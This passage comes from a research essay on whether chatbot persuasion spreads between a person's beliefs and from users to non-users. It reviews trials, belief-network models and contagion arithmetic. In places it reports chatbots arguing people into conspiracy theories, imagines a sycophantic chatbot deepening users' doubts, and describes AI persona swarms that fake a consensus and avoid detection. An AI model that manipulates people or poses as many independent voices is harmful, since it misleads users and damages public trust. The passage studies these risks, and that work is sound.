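where $\Delta H$ is the resulting change in inconsistency and $\beta$ is higher when people pay more attention. For Ruth's loss of faith in the agencies, $\Delta H$ is −0.24. If $\beta$ is 1, the probability is 56%, little better than a coin toss. If $\beta$ is 10, it is 92%. For her return to trusting vaccines, the corresponding figures are 59% and 97%.

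Dalege and van der Does tested the theory on 979 Americans who had at least slight doubts about the safety of either childhood vaccines or genetically modified food. Participants answered questions about related beliefs four times over about a month. Most read a message about the evidence for safety between the second and third times. Those whose beliefs had been less consistent changed more, as the theory predicts. But the correlations were only 0.12 for food and 0.16 for vaccines, so inconsistency accounted for only about 1–3% of the variation in how much people changed.

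Careless answers could also produce some of this pattern. Someone who clicks almost at random will look inconsistent the first time and seem to have changed her mind the next time. The direction of change was also hard to predict. After the reassuring message, an average of 46% of people across the two topics became more accepting and 42% became more sceptical.

People's beliefs about vaccines became more interdependent over the month, mostly between the first and second surveys, before anyone had read the message. Merely answering questions about vaccines seems to have made people connect their beliefs about them. Asking a chatbot about the same vaccine worry week after week might have the same effect, though nobody has tested this.

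### When a chatbot chooses the sources

Guingrich and colleagues describe how an AI system could start such a change through what they call "belief offloading." It begins with uptake, when a person adopts a belief at least partly because of what the AI said. The term doesn't cover someone who asks a chatbot for the arguments on both sides of a policy and then decides for herself. In the next stage, formation, the person reasons or acts on the belief, which strengthens it. By the integration stage, the belief guides the person in new situations without further help from the AI. A cascade may follow, in which the belief leads to other beliefs or changes the connections between them.

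In one of their examples, someone asks a chatbot to help word a complaint to a romantic partner. The chatbot suggests wording but also says the partner was inconsiderate. The user then assumes the partner doesn't respect them, and starts an argument and makes later decisions about the relationship based on that assumption. Eventually the user comes to believe other bad things about the partner.

The case most relevant to science and democracy is what Guingrich and colleagues call "non-basic" offloading. A person accepts an AI's view of which news sources are reliable, then believes what those sources report without checking it. Suppose Ruth's chatbot tells her that a group of independent health writers is more candid than the national agency. She starts reading them, and over the next year she believes what they tell her about flu, cancer screening and, when an election comes, voting machines.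 These beliefs come from the writers, but she holds them because the chatbot changed her mind about whom to trust.

This route doesn't require Ruth to want consistent beliefs or to notice any link between vaccines and voting machines, because somebody she trusts makes the link for her. It could also do a lot of good. If the chatbot had sent her to a children's hospital's website, she might have picked up a year's worth of accurate beliefs.

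Guingrich and colleagues offer a conceptual account without data, and they leave open whether anything measurable predicts which adopted beliefs will last or spread. A trial could randomise what a chatbot tells people about how reliable a source is, then track what they read and believe over several months. Trials that measure opinions straight after a conversation would miss most of this effect, because participants haven't had time to read anything since.

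### A worked example

A made-up example shows why it matters which belief a chatbot changes. Suppose a 10-point change in trust in health agencies causes a 5-point change in belief in vaccine safety, a 4-point change in willingness to follow advice about drugs, and a 1-point change in trust in elections. Suppose also that a 10-point change in belief in vaccine safety causes only a 2-point change in trust in health agencies.

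| What falls by 10 points | Trust in health agencies | Belief in vaccine safety | Following drug advice | Trust in elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in health agencies | −10 | −5 | −4 | −1 |
| Belief in vaccine safety | −2 | −10 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

In the second row, the doubt has to pass through trust in health agencies to reach elections, so the two ties multiply:

$$10 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$$

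Because ties like these are smaller than one, the effect shrinks at every step. Loops can offset some of this, since lower trust reduces belief in vaccine safety, which reduces trust again. With these numbers, each trip around the loop has a tenth of the effect of the one before ($0.5 \times 0.2$), so the loop adds only about 11% to an initial push. The 10-point falls in the table already include this addition.

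A fall of 0.2 points in trust in elections would be almost impossible to detect. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple trial would need roughly 245,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. Detecting the 1-point fall in the first row would take about 10,000 per group, a large but feasible trial. So if a chatbot attacked one vaccine in a trial and researchers found no change in trust in elections, we would still know little about what happens when someone loses trust in health agencies as a whole.

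These ties are also averages, and one person's may be stronger. Ruth seems to think of "officials" as one group that either lies or doesn't. If her tie between health agencies and elections were 0.6 instead of 0.1, the same 10-point rise in doubt about vaccines would lower her trust in elections by 1.2 points, and a 10-point fall in her trust in the agencies would lower it by 6 points.

### Conspiracy theories that nobody mentioned

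The best evidence for spillover between beliefs comes from a 2024 trial in which Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo argue against conspiracy theories. In the first of its two studies, 774 believers also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories. After the debunking conversation, their average belief in the theories they hadn't discussed fell by 3.05 points out of 100. It rose by 1.64 points in the control group, whose conversations were about unrelated subjects such as firefighters.

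The 4.7-point gap is a little over a quarter of the 16.8-point effect on the theory people had discussed. Two months later, belief in the other theories was still 2.46 points lower than before the conversation.

The effect was larger for theories that people initially believed. Belief in those fell by 9.4 points after debunking and by 3.3 points in the control group. A fall in the control group is unsurprising, because high ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again. The difference between the groups was still 5.3 points after two months.

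Persuading someone to believe one conspiracy theory may also strengthen their belief in others. In the first of their later experiments, Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. They found that participants' belief in undiscussed theories moved in the same direction as their belief in the discussed one. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. The researchers corrected the false claims afterwards, but it isn't clear whether that also reversed the increased belief in the undiscussed theories.

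None of this establishes that one belief changed another, because the conversation may have changed several beliefs directly. The chatbot in the 2024 trial encouraged critical thinking as well as supplying evidence. Someone who learns to ask how many people would have had to keep quiet about a faked moon landing can ask the same about a secret cure for cancer. That lesson could directly weaken their belief in any theory it applies to.

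A general lesson could be worse for Ruth than a chain of separate beliefs. A person who hears an argument for a medical conspiracy may conclude that powerful people lie and cover for each other. That conclusion applies to election officials as easily as to vaccine makers, so doubt could spread from one to the other without passing through a series of weakly connected beliefs.

Other trials suggest that changing one belief doesn't always change related ones. The effect of the warnings that Linegar and colleagues gave voters carried over to other election rumours. But in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, enthusiasm for the HPV vaccine didn't carry over to other vaccines. In the trial by Hopkins and colleagues, weaker belief in fraud in 2020 didn't clearly raise confidence in the 2024 count. If enthusiasm for one vaccine doesn't spread to another, doubt about a vaccine seems unlikely to spread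 often to vote counts, though doubt may spread more easily than enthusiasm, which these trials didn't test.

### Persuasion on one issue at a time

Political scientists have long looked for spillover between opinions. In 1964, Philip Converse distinguished two ways opinions can be connected. Under static constraint, knowing one of a person's opinions helps to predict the others. Under dynamic constraint, changing one opinion leads the person to change the others. Researchers can measure static constraint with a survey, but to measure dynamic constraint they have to change one opinion and see whether the others change too.

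Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, tested whether changing people's views on one issue changes their views on others. They used four newspaper opinion pieces that argued for libertarian positions on rail funding, a flat tax, veterans' health care and Wall Street. One reported that more than 57,000 veterans had waited at least three months for a doctor's appointment. They randomly assigned people to read one piece or none, then asked everyone 16 questions covering all four issues.

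This is fairly close to the reasoning in Ruth's story. Someone who reads that the government fails sick veterans might conclude that it can't be trusted with railways or banks either. Coppock and Green expected that if the pieces changed opinions on other issues, they would do it by reducing trust in government.

The experiment used two online samples of the public and an elite sample of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance. The table gives the shifts in standard deviations.

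| Sample | Average correlation between opinions on different issues | Shift on the issue people read about | Shift on the other issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,001 people from Mechanical Turk | 0.06 | 0.42 SD | 0.004 SD |
| 2,181 members of the elite | 0.22 | 0.22 SD | 0.01 SD |
| 2,524 people from Lucid | 0.00 | 0.25 SD | −0.02 SD |

The pieces persuaded people, and part of the change lasted at least a month, but opinions on the other issues didn't change. Of 144 tests for spillover, nine were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about seven. *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)*, which corrects the pooled figure in the original article, reports an average spillover of −1.7% of the direct effect, with a margin of error from −8% to 6%.

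The result is less decisive than it looks because opinions on different issues were almost uncorrelated to begin with in the two public samples, so there was little reason to expect one to change another. The elite sample offers a better test because its members' opinions were correlated, but its margin of error was much wider, from about −26% to 26% of the direct effect. If a correlation of 0.22 meant that 22% of a change carried over, it could have gone undetected in this sample.

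Coppock and Green therefore also tried issues with closer connections. In one experiment, they asked whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For half of the participants, the question specified employers with deeply held religious convictions. This wording raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale but didn't change answers to later questions about same-sex marriage and school prayer. However, it also changed what was being asked, so people may have agreed more because they saw religious employers as a special case, without changing their minds.

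In a more convincing experiment, some participants saw a graph that made the growth in American income inequality look dramatic, and others saw the same data on a scale that made it look small. The share who thought inequality had grown was about 25 percentage points higher among those who saw the dramatic graph. But the graph hardly affected whether people considered the economic system fair. Belief in its fairness fell by 0.18 standard deviations in the original study and 0.07 in a repeat, and each fall could have been due to chance.

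Trust may also be less central than the worked example assumes. Coppock and Green cite experiments in which Peyton changed people's trust in government but found no effect on their support for redistributing income. This result may not carry over to vaccination, since a person can distrust the government and still want it to tax the rich. But these are among the few experiments that have changed a supposedly central attitude and looked for effects on others.

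There are exceptions. Coppock and Green point to a study by Broockman and Kalla in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed opinions about gay rights. Baron (2022), in *Dynamic Constraint and the Politics of Nuclear Attitudes*, found that attitudes to nuclear energy and nuclear weapons are related, and considers Coppock and Green's framework too pessimistic about whether researchers can identify dynamic constraint, where changing one attitude changes another. In both cases, the subjects are close enough that one argument could easily apply to both.

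Published studies may even make spillover look more common than it is. The sociologist Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, writes that many researchers have looked for this spillover, called dynamic constraint, but rarely found it and left their results unpublished.

### Why beliefs go together without changing together

Surveys might well find that people who distrust vaccines also distrust elections. This wouldn't show that one kind of distrust causes the other, because both could come from the same source. Suppose a podcast tells its listeners that vaccines are dangerous and elections are rigged. If listening has a standardised effect of 0.6 on each belief, and nothing else connects them, the correlation between them will be

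$$0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$$

even though the causal tie between the two beliefs is zero. Persuading a listener that vaccines are safe would then leave his view of elections exactly where it was.

The same problem affects attempts to draw belief networks from survey data. Dalege and van der Does estimated the ties between beliefs from partial correlations, which measure how closely two beliefs go together after accounting for all the other measured beliefs. They first removed each person's average level of belief, so that the ties reflect changes within people and not just differences between them. This is an improvement, but if a listener hears a new episode between two surveys, both beliefs may change at once and seem connected.

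Beliefs that usually go together across a society may also not be connected in any one person's mind. In the Niskanen Center's *How we connect our political beliefs*, the psychologist Mark Brandt discusses research which found that the two patterns don't necessarily match, and that the connections in a person's own mind were a better guide to how opinions change than the pattern across society. For example, one person may link health agencies with election officials, while her neighbour thinks of the agencies as scientists and of the people counting votes as volunteers from church.

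Social pressure can also make people's opinions more ideologically consistent. *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (2023) reports that a fair number of people with ideologically inconsistent views know that their views are inconsistent. When the researchers reminded participants of ideological norms before asking about policies, the participants' answers fitted those norms better. The participants were presumably responding to the norms rather than rethinking their politics during the survey.

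Coppock and Green found something similar among people who wanted a smaller government but more social spending. These people made up 30% of one sample and 24% of another. When prompted to be more consistent, those who wanted a smaller government reduced their support for spending by 0.17 points on the answer scale in one sample and 0.15 in the other. Coppock and Green suspect that elites hold consistent opinions partly because other people scold them for being inconsistent.

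This suggests one way a chatbot could differ from a newspaper article. Someone who reads an article about vaccines may never ask what it implies about elections. Keskintürk mentions "cognitive intractability" as a promising explanation for why spillover is so rare. Roughly, this means that working out all the implications of a new belief is too hard. A chatbot could work them out for the user. If Ruth said that she no longer believed the health agency but still trusted the vote count, it could ask her why she treated them differently. Strictly speaking, the chatbot would then be persuading her about elections directly, but she might well feel that she had reached the conclusion herself.

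### The reasons behind an attitude

Spillover may be stronger between an attitude and the reasons for it than between two separate issues. In *When Information Affects Attitudes*, Velez, Liu and Clifford (2026) used a language model to ask people about an issue they felt strongly about and the belief most central to their position. The study then randomly assigned participants to read a factual argument against that central belief, an argument against another relevant belief they hadn't mentioned, or unrelated material.

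Each argument weakened the belief it addressed, and the effects were still there a week later. But arguing against the belief people had called central changed their overall attitude more, and the change lasted longer. So a fact can be relevant to an issue and still have little to do with why a particular person holds her view.

Coppock and Green mostly looked for effects on neighbouring issues, while Velez, Liu and Clifford looked for effects on the attitude that a belief supported, which helps to reconcile their results. The link between neighbouring issues seems to be weak, and the link between a belief and the attitude it supports seems to be stronger. However, the arguments against central beliefs may also have persuaded people about the issue directly, since they addressed what was already on people's minds.

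The fact that most damages trust in health agencies may therefore have nothing to do with vaccines. Suppose Ruth trusts the agency mainly because she thinks its advisers have no financial stake in their advice. She asks her chatbot who pays them, and it lists real consulting fees and research grants without mentioning the rules on conflicts of interest. That answer could damage her trust more than a long argument about side effects. Her neighbour, who trusts the agency because an aunt worked there, might read the same list without losing any trust.

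Ruth's questions reveal this weak point, so a chatbot can find it without a secret profile of her. The same information would help a chatbot trying to reassure her, and could explain part of the success of debunking. Costello and colleagues gave their model each person's reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, so it could respond to only those reasons.

### How a network repairs itself or resists repair

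Trust can spread between linked beliefs, as doubt can. In the worked example, a 10-point rise in trust in health agencies would raise belief in vaccine safety by 5 points, willingness to follow drug advice by 4 and trust in elections by 1. This assumes that gains in trust spread as much as losses do. Nobody has measured whether that is true, and trust may be easier to lose than to regain.

Even with equal ties, repair can be slow if it starts with a belief that fell only because another did. Suppose Ruth's trust in the agency has fallen by 10 points, which lowered her belief in vaccine safety by 5. A chatbot then explains the evidence well, and she regains all 5 points. The tie from that belief back to trust is 0.2, so her trust in the agency rises by only 1 point. She vaccinates her son but still thinks the agency is hiding something when she hears the next rumour.

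Low trust can also make the correction less effective. In the 2024 trial by Costello and colleagues, debunking worked better on people who trusted institutions and AI more, and less well on people who considered the conspiracy theory important to their view of the world. Among those who rated it most important, belief fell by 5.8 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for participants as a whole in the two studies. The beliefs that could most change other beliefs may therefore also be the hardest to change, which gives some protection to people whose trust in medicine is central to how they see the world.

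The formula from Dalege and colleagues shows how this protection could work. If five beliefs, each at 0.6, support Ruth's confidence in vaccines through ties of 0.3, their combined pull is $5 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. An outside influence has to push harder than 0.9 in the other direction before disbelief becomes the more consistent position. With only one supporting belief, any push above 0.18 would be enough.

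A chatbot's influence may end with the conversation, while the beliefs that supported a person's original view remain and lead them to return to it. This might be one reason most of the political persuasion in the trials faded within months, though forgetting would explain it just as well. Debunking a conspiracy theory, by contrast, also weakened belief in unrelated conspiracy theories, and its effects lasted at least two months. Even theories about unrelated subjects may support each other. If so, debunking one left people with fewer beliefs that could lead them to return to it.

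But if enough of the supporting beliefs change, they begin to sustain the doubt. Dalege and colleagues describe how a network of beliefs can get stuck. Each belief fits the ones closest to it well enough that no single change seems like an improvement, even though a different overall view would be more consistent. In their model, this usually happens when attention is very high, and the network can get unstuck only if attention drops somewhat. By autumn, Ruth may be stuck in this way. She thinks about vaccines constantly, and each time someone corrects one of her doubts, the others make the correction look suspicious. Someone trying to help her would do better to ask which doubt the rest depend on than to correct the one she mentioned last.

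## Do the effects spread to people who never used the chatbot?

Chatbots could affect people who never use them through contagion, in which a chatbot persuades one person, who then persuades others. For example, a chatbot convinces Ruth that health agencies are hiding vaccine injuries and that officials miscounted the vote, and she tells her sister over dinner. If her sister believes her, the chatbot has influenced someone who has never used one.

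Non-users can also be affected by common influence, in which millions of people consult the same few models and shift in the same direction without talking to each other. Ruth's sister might keep all her opinions and still live under the government those users elect, or catch measles because they stopped vaccinating. In a third process, false consensus, AI accounts pose as ordinary people online and change what a reader thinks everyone else believes.

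Field trials show that people influence those around them, but the clearest trials involved voting and health advice rather than distrust, and none of them used a chatbot. The case for common influence is stronger, because it only requires chatbots to affect individual users in the same direction.

### From one housemate to the other

People who live together tend to vote alike. They may influence each other, but they may also have chosen each other for their similar views or watch the same news. *Is Voting Contagious?* (Nickerson, 2008) tested for influence in households with two registered voters. Canvassers gave whoever answered the door either an appeal to vote or, as a placebo, a pitch about recycling. Nickerson then compared turnout among the people who hadn't answered the door. In two experiments, 60% of the increase in the propensity to vote passed to the other person.

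Some of this may not have come from conversation between housemates, since the second person could have overheard the canvasser. Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues (2017), in *How Voter Mobilization from Short Text Messages Travels within Households and Families*, instead sent young Danish voters text messages, which others in the household were unlikely to see. About 30% of the effect spread to those others, even to parents.

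Voting may be unusually easy to pass on, because a person can go along with someone to the polling station without changing his mind about anything. Convincing a sister that officials faked a count is probably harder, so 30% and 60% are likely too high for beliefs like Ruth's.

Nobody seems to have run a trial of this kind with a chatbot, although Nickerson's design would suit one well. Researchers could have one housemate talk to a persuasive or a neutral chatbot, then survey the other housemate. If the conversation moved the first housemate by 0.36 SD, as the open conversation about universal basic income did, and a tenth of that reached the second, the trial would need about 12,000 households per group to reliably detect the effect on the second housemate. If 30% reached the second, it would need about 1,350 per group.

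### Facts spread more easily than habits

*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) tested whether health advice spread through 176 isolated villages in Honduras. The researchers mapped who was close to whom among 24,702 people. Health workers visited some households every month for 22 months to talk about subjects such as breastfeeding, treating diarrhoea and preparing for a birth. The researchers varied the share of households visited in each village, from none to all. They later surveyed everyone, including people no health worker had visited.

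Of 117 outcomes, 33 showed a clear effect in visited households, and 18 showed spillover to others. Some effects reached friends of friends. Knowledge spread more easily than practices, and outcomes that were easier to change also spread further. Whether people adopted a practice depended more on how many households in the village received visits, perhaps because people wanted to see several neighbours do it first.

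By analogy, a specific claim that Ruth got from her chatbot would probably spread further than her decision not to vaccinate. The trial provides little evidence about trust, since only five of its 117 outcomes were attitudes. It also shows that effects can take a lot of effort to spread, because most outcomes showed no clear spillover even after nearly two years of home visits, a much stronger intervention than any in the chatbot trials.

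### How many people have to say it?

Some information spreads like a cold, which people can catch from a single contact. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call this a simple contagion. In a complex contagion, people need confirmation from several sources before they find information credible or adopt something new.

Suppose each friend who repeats a rumour has a separate 10% chance of convincing you. Two friends then have a 19% chance of convincing you ($1 - 0.9^2$). This is still a simple contagion, because the second friend is as likely to convince you as the first. In a complex contagion, one friend might have a 1% chance and two friends together a 30% chance, because the second makes the first more believable.

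People often seem to need to see several others adopt a political idea before they adopt it themselves. The review *Complex Contagions* (2017) reports that people's use of political hashtags is strongly correlated with seeing several others use them, while a ready-made share button lets information spread through single contacts. This correlation is hard to interpret, because someone whose friends all use a hashtag probably already shared their politics.

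Experiments avoid that problem. In *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) used a country-scale marketing trial in which either one or two of a person's friends, chosen at random, were encouraged to share a mobile data coupon. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026), a summary of research in this area, says that controlled experiments have found direct evidence that multiple exposures reinforce one another. However, accepting a coupon is very different from losing trust in elections.

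People may need only one informed contact to learn a simple fact. *The Role of Health Networks in Disseminating Knowledge about Infant HIV Testing* found that people in rural Uganda were more likely to know when babies should be tested for HIV if at least one person in their network knew. Having more contacts who knew made no clear difference. The study wasn't an experiment, so it can't establish that people learned this from their contacts.

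How much confirmation someone needs also depends on what she already believes. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026) models people who each have a network of beliefs and influence one another. In the model, someone whose beliefs fit together well resists a contrary view until enough of her contacts challenge those beliefs, and then her chance of changing her mind rises sharply. Ruth may persuade her sister over one dinner if her sister is already somewhat suspicious of the agencies, but probably can't do it alone if her sister's doctor, friends and own experience all support trusting them.

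This greatly affects how far a belief can spread. Suppose everyone has three close contacts, and chatbots have persuaded some people scattered at random through the population.

| Share of people persuaded | Have at least one persuaded contact | Have at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% |

If people adopt a belief only after two of their contacts confirm it, the belief will hardly spread while only one person in a hundred holds it. When the share of persuaded people rises from 10% to 50%, the share with at least two persuaded contacts rises about eighteenfold. The spread from person to person may therefore remain negligible for a long time and then quickly become important, particularly if many people consult the same models and change their beliefs at the same time.

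Real social networks are clustered. The parents in Ruth's group chat may all know each other, so once two of them have doubts, the rest hear the same thing from both. But people in a close group mostly repeat things to each other, which keeps the belief from reaching outsiders. In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2025) use a model to examine when the extra confirmation in clustered networks makes up for their shorter reach.

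### What people are willing to pass on

Ruth also has to be willing to repeat what she has come to believe. In their fourth experiment on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about the theory they had chosen and say how likely they would be to share it, both before and after talking with a chatbot. The posts were mock because getting people to publish conspiracy theories would have been unethical. The researchers counted someone as willing to share a post if they put the chance above 50%.

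After debunking, the share of people willing to post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Bunking had much less effect. The share willing to post in support rose by 8.8 points after conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, 8.5 with Grok 4 and about 4 with Gemini 3 Pro, but each rise could have been due to chance. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, the share willing to post in support fell by 20.8 points.

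Differences in belief don't explain this gap, since the first three models changed beliefs by similar amounts in both directions. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Consistent with this, debunking reduced people's willingness to share the theory even when it didn't reduce their belief in it.

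If the same is true of real posts, corrections spread further than the falsehoods they correct, even when a chatbot is equally good at persuading people of both. But Ruth risks less by confiding in her sister than by posting in public, so we can learn little about private conversations from mock posts. Nobody in the experiment read the posts, so we also don't know whether they would have persuaded anyone.

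The message can also change as people pass it on. Carlson's *Through the grapevine* reports a telephone-game experiment in which what people told each other differed from the news articles they had read. Ruth's chatbot may have hedged every statement about side effects, but she might leave out the hedges when she repeats those statements.

### Changing whom people follow

A chatbot might also affect a social network by changing whom people listen to. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) tested this around the 2024 US election with 1,265 people, who took part in groups of 10 to 28. Each person used a five-point scale to rate how much they believed a political statement, saw three responses from others, and could then revise their rating.

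All three responses came from other participants in the control group, while an LLM wrote one of the three in the other group. The researchers had told the LLM whether the statement was true, and it adapted its message to the person's likely news sources and style of argument. Ratings moved towards the truth by an average of 0.35 points in the group with the LLM and 0.10 points in the control group.

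Participants then chose three of six accounts to follow. Of those with an LLM in their network, 70.2% followed it at least once, and more than half of these followed it in all three rounds. About half of the group said afterwards that they had interacted with a bot, so suspecting this didn't stop people from listening to it. The group also seemed to choose more accurate humans to follow, whose beliefs averaged 1.55 on a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4 (least accurate), compared with 2.02 in the control group.

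Part of that second result may come from how Proma and colleagues calculated it. They left the most accurate account out of each person's average, so that the always accurate LLM wouldn't distort the comparison. This removed the LLM for people who followed it and kept both their human choices, while for people in the control group it removed the best of three human choices and kept the two worst. If everyone had chosen humans at random, and people's ratings were equally common at each point on the scale, this alone would have made LLM followers' scores about 0.6 points better than other people's. The gap between the groups was 0.46 points, and not everyone with an LLM followed it, so the calculation could explain much of the gap.

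The experiment also doesn't measure whether the effects spread to non-users, because everyone in the treatment group had their own LLM. It shows that people will choose to keep hearing from a chatbot after one exchange, and Proma and colleagues warn that a malicious version could spread misinformation in the same way. If it also led people to choose less accurate friends, its influence could continue through those friends after the conversation ended.

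### The multiplier

Simple arithmetic shows how much contagion could add. Suppose a chatbot shifts a person's belief by an amount $d$. That person has $c$ contacts and passes on a share $p$ of the shift to each, so together the contacts shift by $cp \times d$. They each pass on the same share to $c$ new people, and so on:

$$d\,(1 + cp + (cp)^2 + \dots) = \frac{d}{1 - cp}$$

If each person passes a fraction $p$ of their shift to each of $c$ contacts, the total effect levels off only when $cp$ is below 1. With three contacts and a tenth of the shift passed to each, the first round adds 30% of the direct effect, the second adds 9% and the third adds 2.7%. Over all rounds, the total is 1.43 times the direct effect.

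| Contacts ($c$) | Share passed to each ($p$) | $cp$ | Total effect, as a multiple of the direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 1.02 | Keeps growing |

A cascade sustains itself only if $cp$ is at least 1, so that each round is at least as large as the one before. Even then, it would eventually run out of new people. When $cp$ is just below 1, small changes in it greatly change the total effect, so predicting a tenfold effect requires knowing $p$ very precisely. Nobody has measured $p$ for beliefs that came from a chatbot.

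With a multiplier of 1.43, the 0.034 SD shift from the eight-week field trial becomes a total of about 0.049 SD per user, most of which is the user's own shift. Each of the three contacts shifts by only 0.0034 SD, and a trial would need about 1.4 million people per group to detect that reliably. Contagion therefore can't make a tiny direct effect important unless $cp$ is close to 1.

Nickerson's 60% can't apply to every contact. If each voter passed on 60% of the effect to three new people, $cp$ would be 1.8, and a modest get-out-the-vote campaign would eventually get nearly everyone to vote. The 60% must apply only to people who live together, or the effect must stop spreading soon after the first step. In a household of two, passing on 60% makes the total effect 1.6 times the direct effect.

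Marketing data also suggest that cascades usually die out. *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (Watts, Peretti and Frumin, 2007) estimated how many new people each participant brought in during several online campaigns, which corresponds to $cp$. The figures were all below 1: 0.041 for a detergent promotion, 0.583 for a gun-control petition, 0.769 for a hurricane-relief appeal and 0.86 for a set of adverts. *The Myth About Viral Marketing*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes research in which fewer than 4% of online cascades extended more than one person beyond the first adopter.

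These figures count people who clicked or signed up, which is easier than changing one's mind about a health agency. The model's constant $p$ is also only a rough approximation. In the detergent campaign, each person in the original audience brought in about 0.04 others, while each person recruited by a friend brought in about 0.14.

But a large starting audience can matter more than a high multiplier. The detergent promotion had the weakest spread of all, yet it began with 960,954 people and reached 40,679 more. The hurricane appeal spread much better, but it began with 7,064 people and reached only 23,544 more. Watts and colleagues call starting with a large audience "big seed" marketing. About half of US adults already use chatbots, so even a multiplier of 1.1 would affect many non-users if the direct effect were large.

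### Simulated networks

Some researchers study contagion in networks made up entirely of AI agents, where they can record every message. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 simulations with 18 to 42 agents each. In each simulation, one or two agents argued for a position on a policy over ten rounds, while the others read, shared and replied to posts. Direct contact with these persuaders predicted how the other agents' stances changed. Posts passed on by peers were also associated with stance changes, but less strongly.

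This shows that influence can pass through agents that nobody told to persuade, but it is weak evidence about people. Within each simulation, every agent ran on the same language model, and the researchers set each agent's starting beliefs according to its position in the network. The agents also had no families, jobs or fear of embarrassment. When two persuaders argued opposite sides, the agents' average stance stayed close to the opinion the model had given before the simulation, so the result reflects that model more than public opinion.

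The researchers also measured belief in an unusual way, by averaging the probabilities the model gave to seven possible answers after each round. Agents rarely mentioned changes of stance in their posts. A simulation like this can help researchers design a trial with people, but it can't supply a realistic value of $p$.

### When everyone asks the same models

Common influence doesn't depend on $p$. Suppose a million people vote on a question they know nothing about, and each chooses as if by tossing a coin. Their choices mostly cancel out, and the result will typically be within about 0.05 percentage points of 50%. If a widely used chatbot then makes one voter in a hundred switch from no to yes, the result moves by a full percentage point. Adding another million voters doesn't reduce that shift if the chatbot affects them too.

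The same is true when people estimate something, such as how risky a vaccine is. If each person's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and any two people's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average error among $n$ people is

$$\sigma \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{n}}$$

If a million people's errors are uncorrelated, the error in the group's average is typically about $0.001\sigma$. If the correlation is just 0.01, it rises to about $0.1\sigma$, because averaging over more people reduces the independent errors but not the shared ones. A shared chatbot can still be an improvement if it replaces a less accurate source, but when it is wrong, fewer people will be able to notice.

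Chatbots can also push different users in different directions. A sycophantic chatbot that makes doubters more doubtful and trusting people more trusting might leave average trust unchanged. That would matter little in a referendum but a lot in an outbreak, because the doubters' children would be unvaccinated however much everyone else trusted their doctors. If those families live near each other, measles could spread among them even if the national vaccination rate were high.

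A chatbot's influence may also last longer than influence between people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that chatbots shifted people's moral judgments and that the shifts were still present 14 days later. Earlier research had found that conformity with other people typically fades in about three days. These results come from different experiments, so this isn't a fair comparison. But if the difference holds, Ruth's sister could return to her old views within days, while Ruth goes back to the chatbot. The paper also warns that people's reasoning could become less diverse as they align with AI perspectives.

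Chatbots' influence on a whole population is hard to measure because there is no similar country where nobody uses them. Researchers could learn something from sudden changes to one company's model. When Grok's answers on abortion changed between February and July 2026, for example, they could have checked whether its users' opinions moved relative to those of people who used other chatbots. They would have needed to survey the same people before and after the change, since users who disliked it might have left.

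### Faking a majority

Ruth's sister might also change her mind because she thinks everyone else has. Suppose she reads 20 comments about vaccine safety in a parents' forum, and six of them express doubts. If an operator adds 20 AI accounts that each post one doubtful comment, 26 of the 40 comments will express doubts. Doubters will appear to be a 65% majority instead of a 30% minority, even though no real parent has changed their mind.

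Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, call this synthetic consensus. They describe "swarms" in which one operator runs thousands of AI personas that coordinate, join online communities and learn which messages work. Older bots were fairly easy to detect because they repeated the same script. The AI personas could vary their slang and posting times, and spend months becoming familiar members of a group before mentioning a vaccine or a vote count.

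A swarm exploits the need for several confirming contacts by supplying them all from a single source. The second and third people who repeat a rumour make it more credible only because they seem independent of the first. A swarm could also weaken resistance to persuasion. In the BENDING model of beliefs, a person's ideas about what others think help hold her own beliefs in place, so a false picture of what other parents think would remove some of that support.

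Accounts run by software can already supply this kind of repetition. *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (2017) describes an experiment in which students in Denmark built a network of Twitter bots that attracted many human followers. Many people followed more than one bot, so the researchers could study how people responded when different numbers of bots shared the same hashtag. They found evidence of complex contagion, in which hearing something from several sources makes people more likely to spread it. These bots predated modern chatbots and couldn't hold a convincing conversation.

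People also respond when an AI system appears to change its mind. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment in which one AI agent tried to persuade participants while another joined them as a listener. When the listening agent accepted the argument partway through, participants became noticeably more willing to accept it too. When it held out to the end, they found the conversation less persuasive, and their attitudes to eating habits changed less than in the control condition. This suggests that one visible dissenter can protect people from persuasion, so a real parent who speaks up in the forum might do more good than you would expect from one comment.

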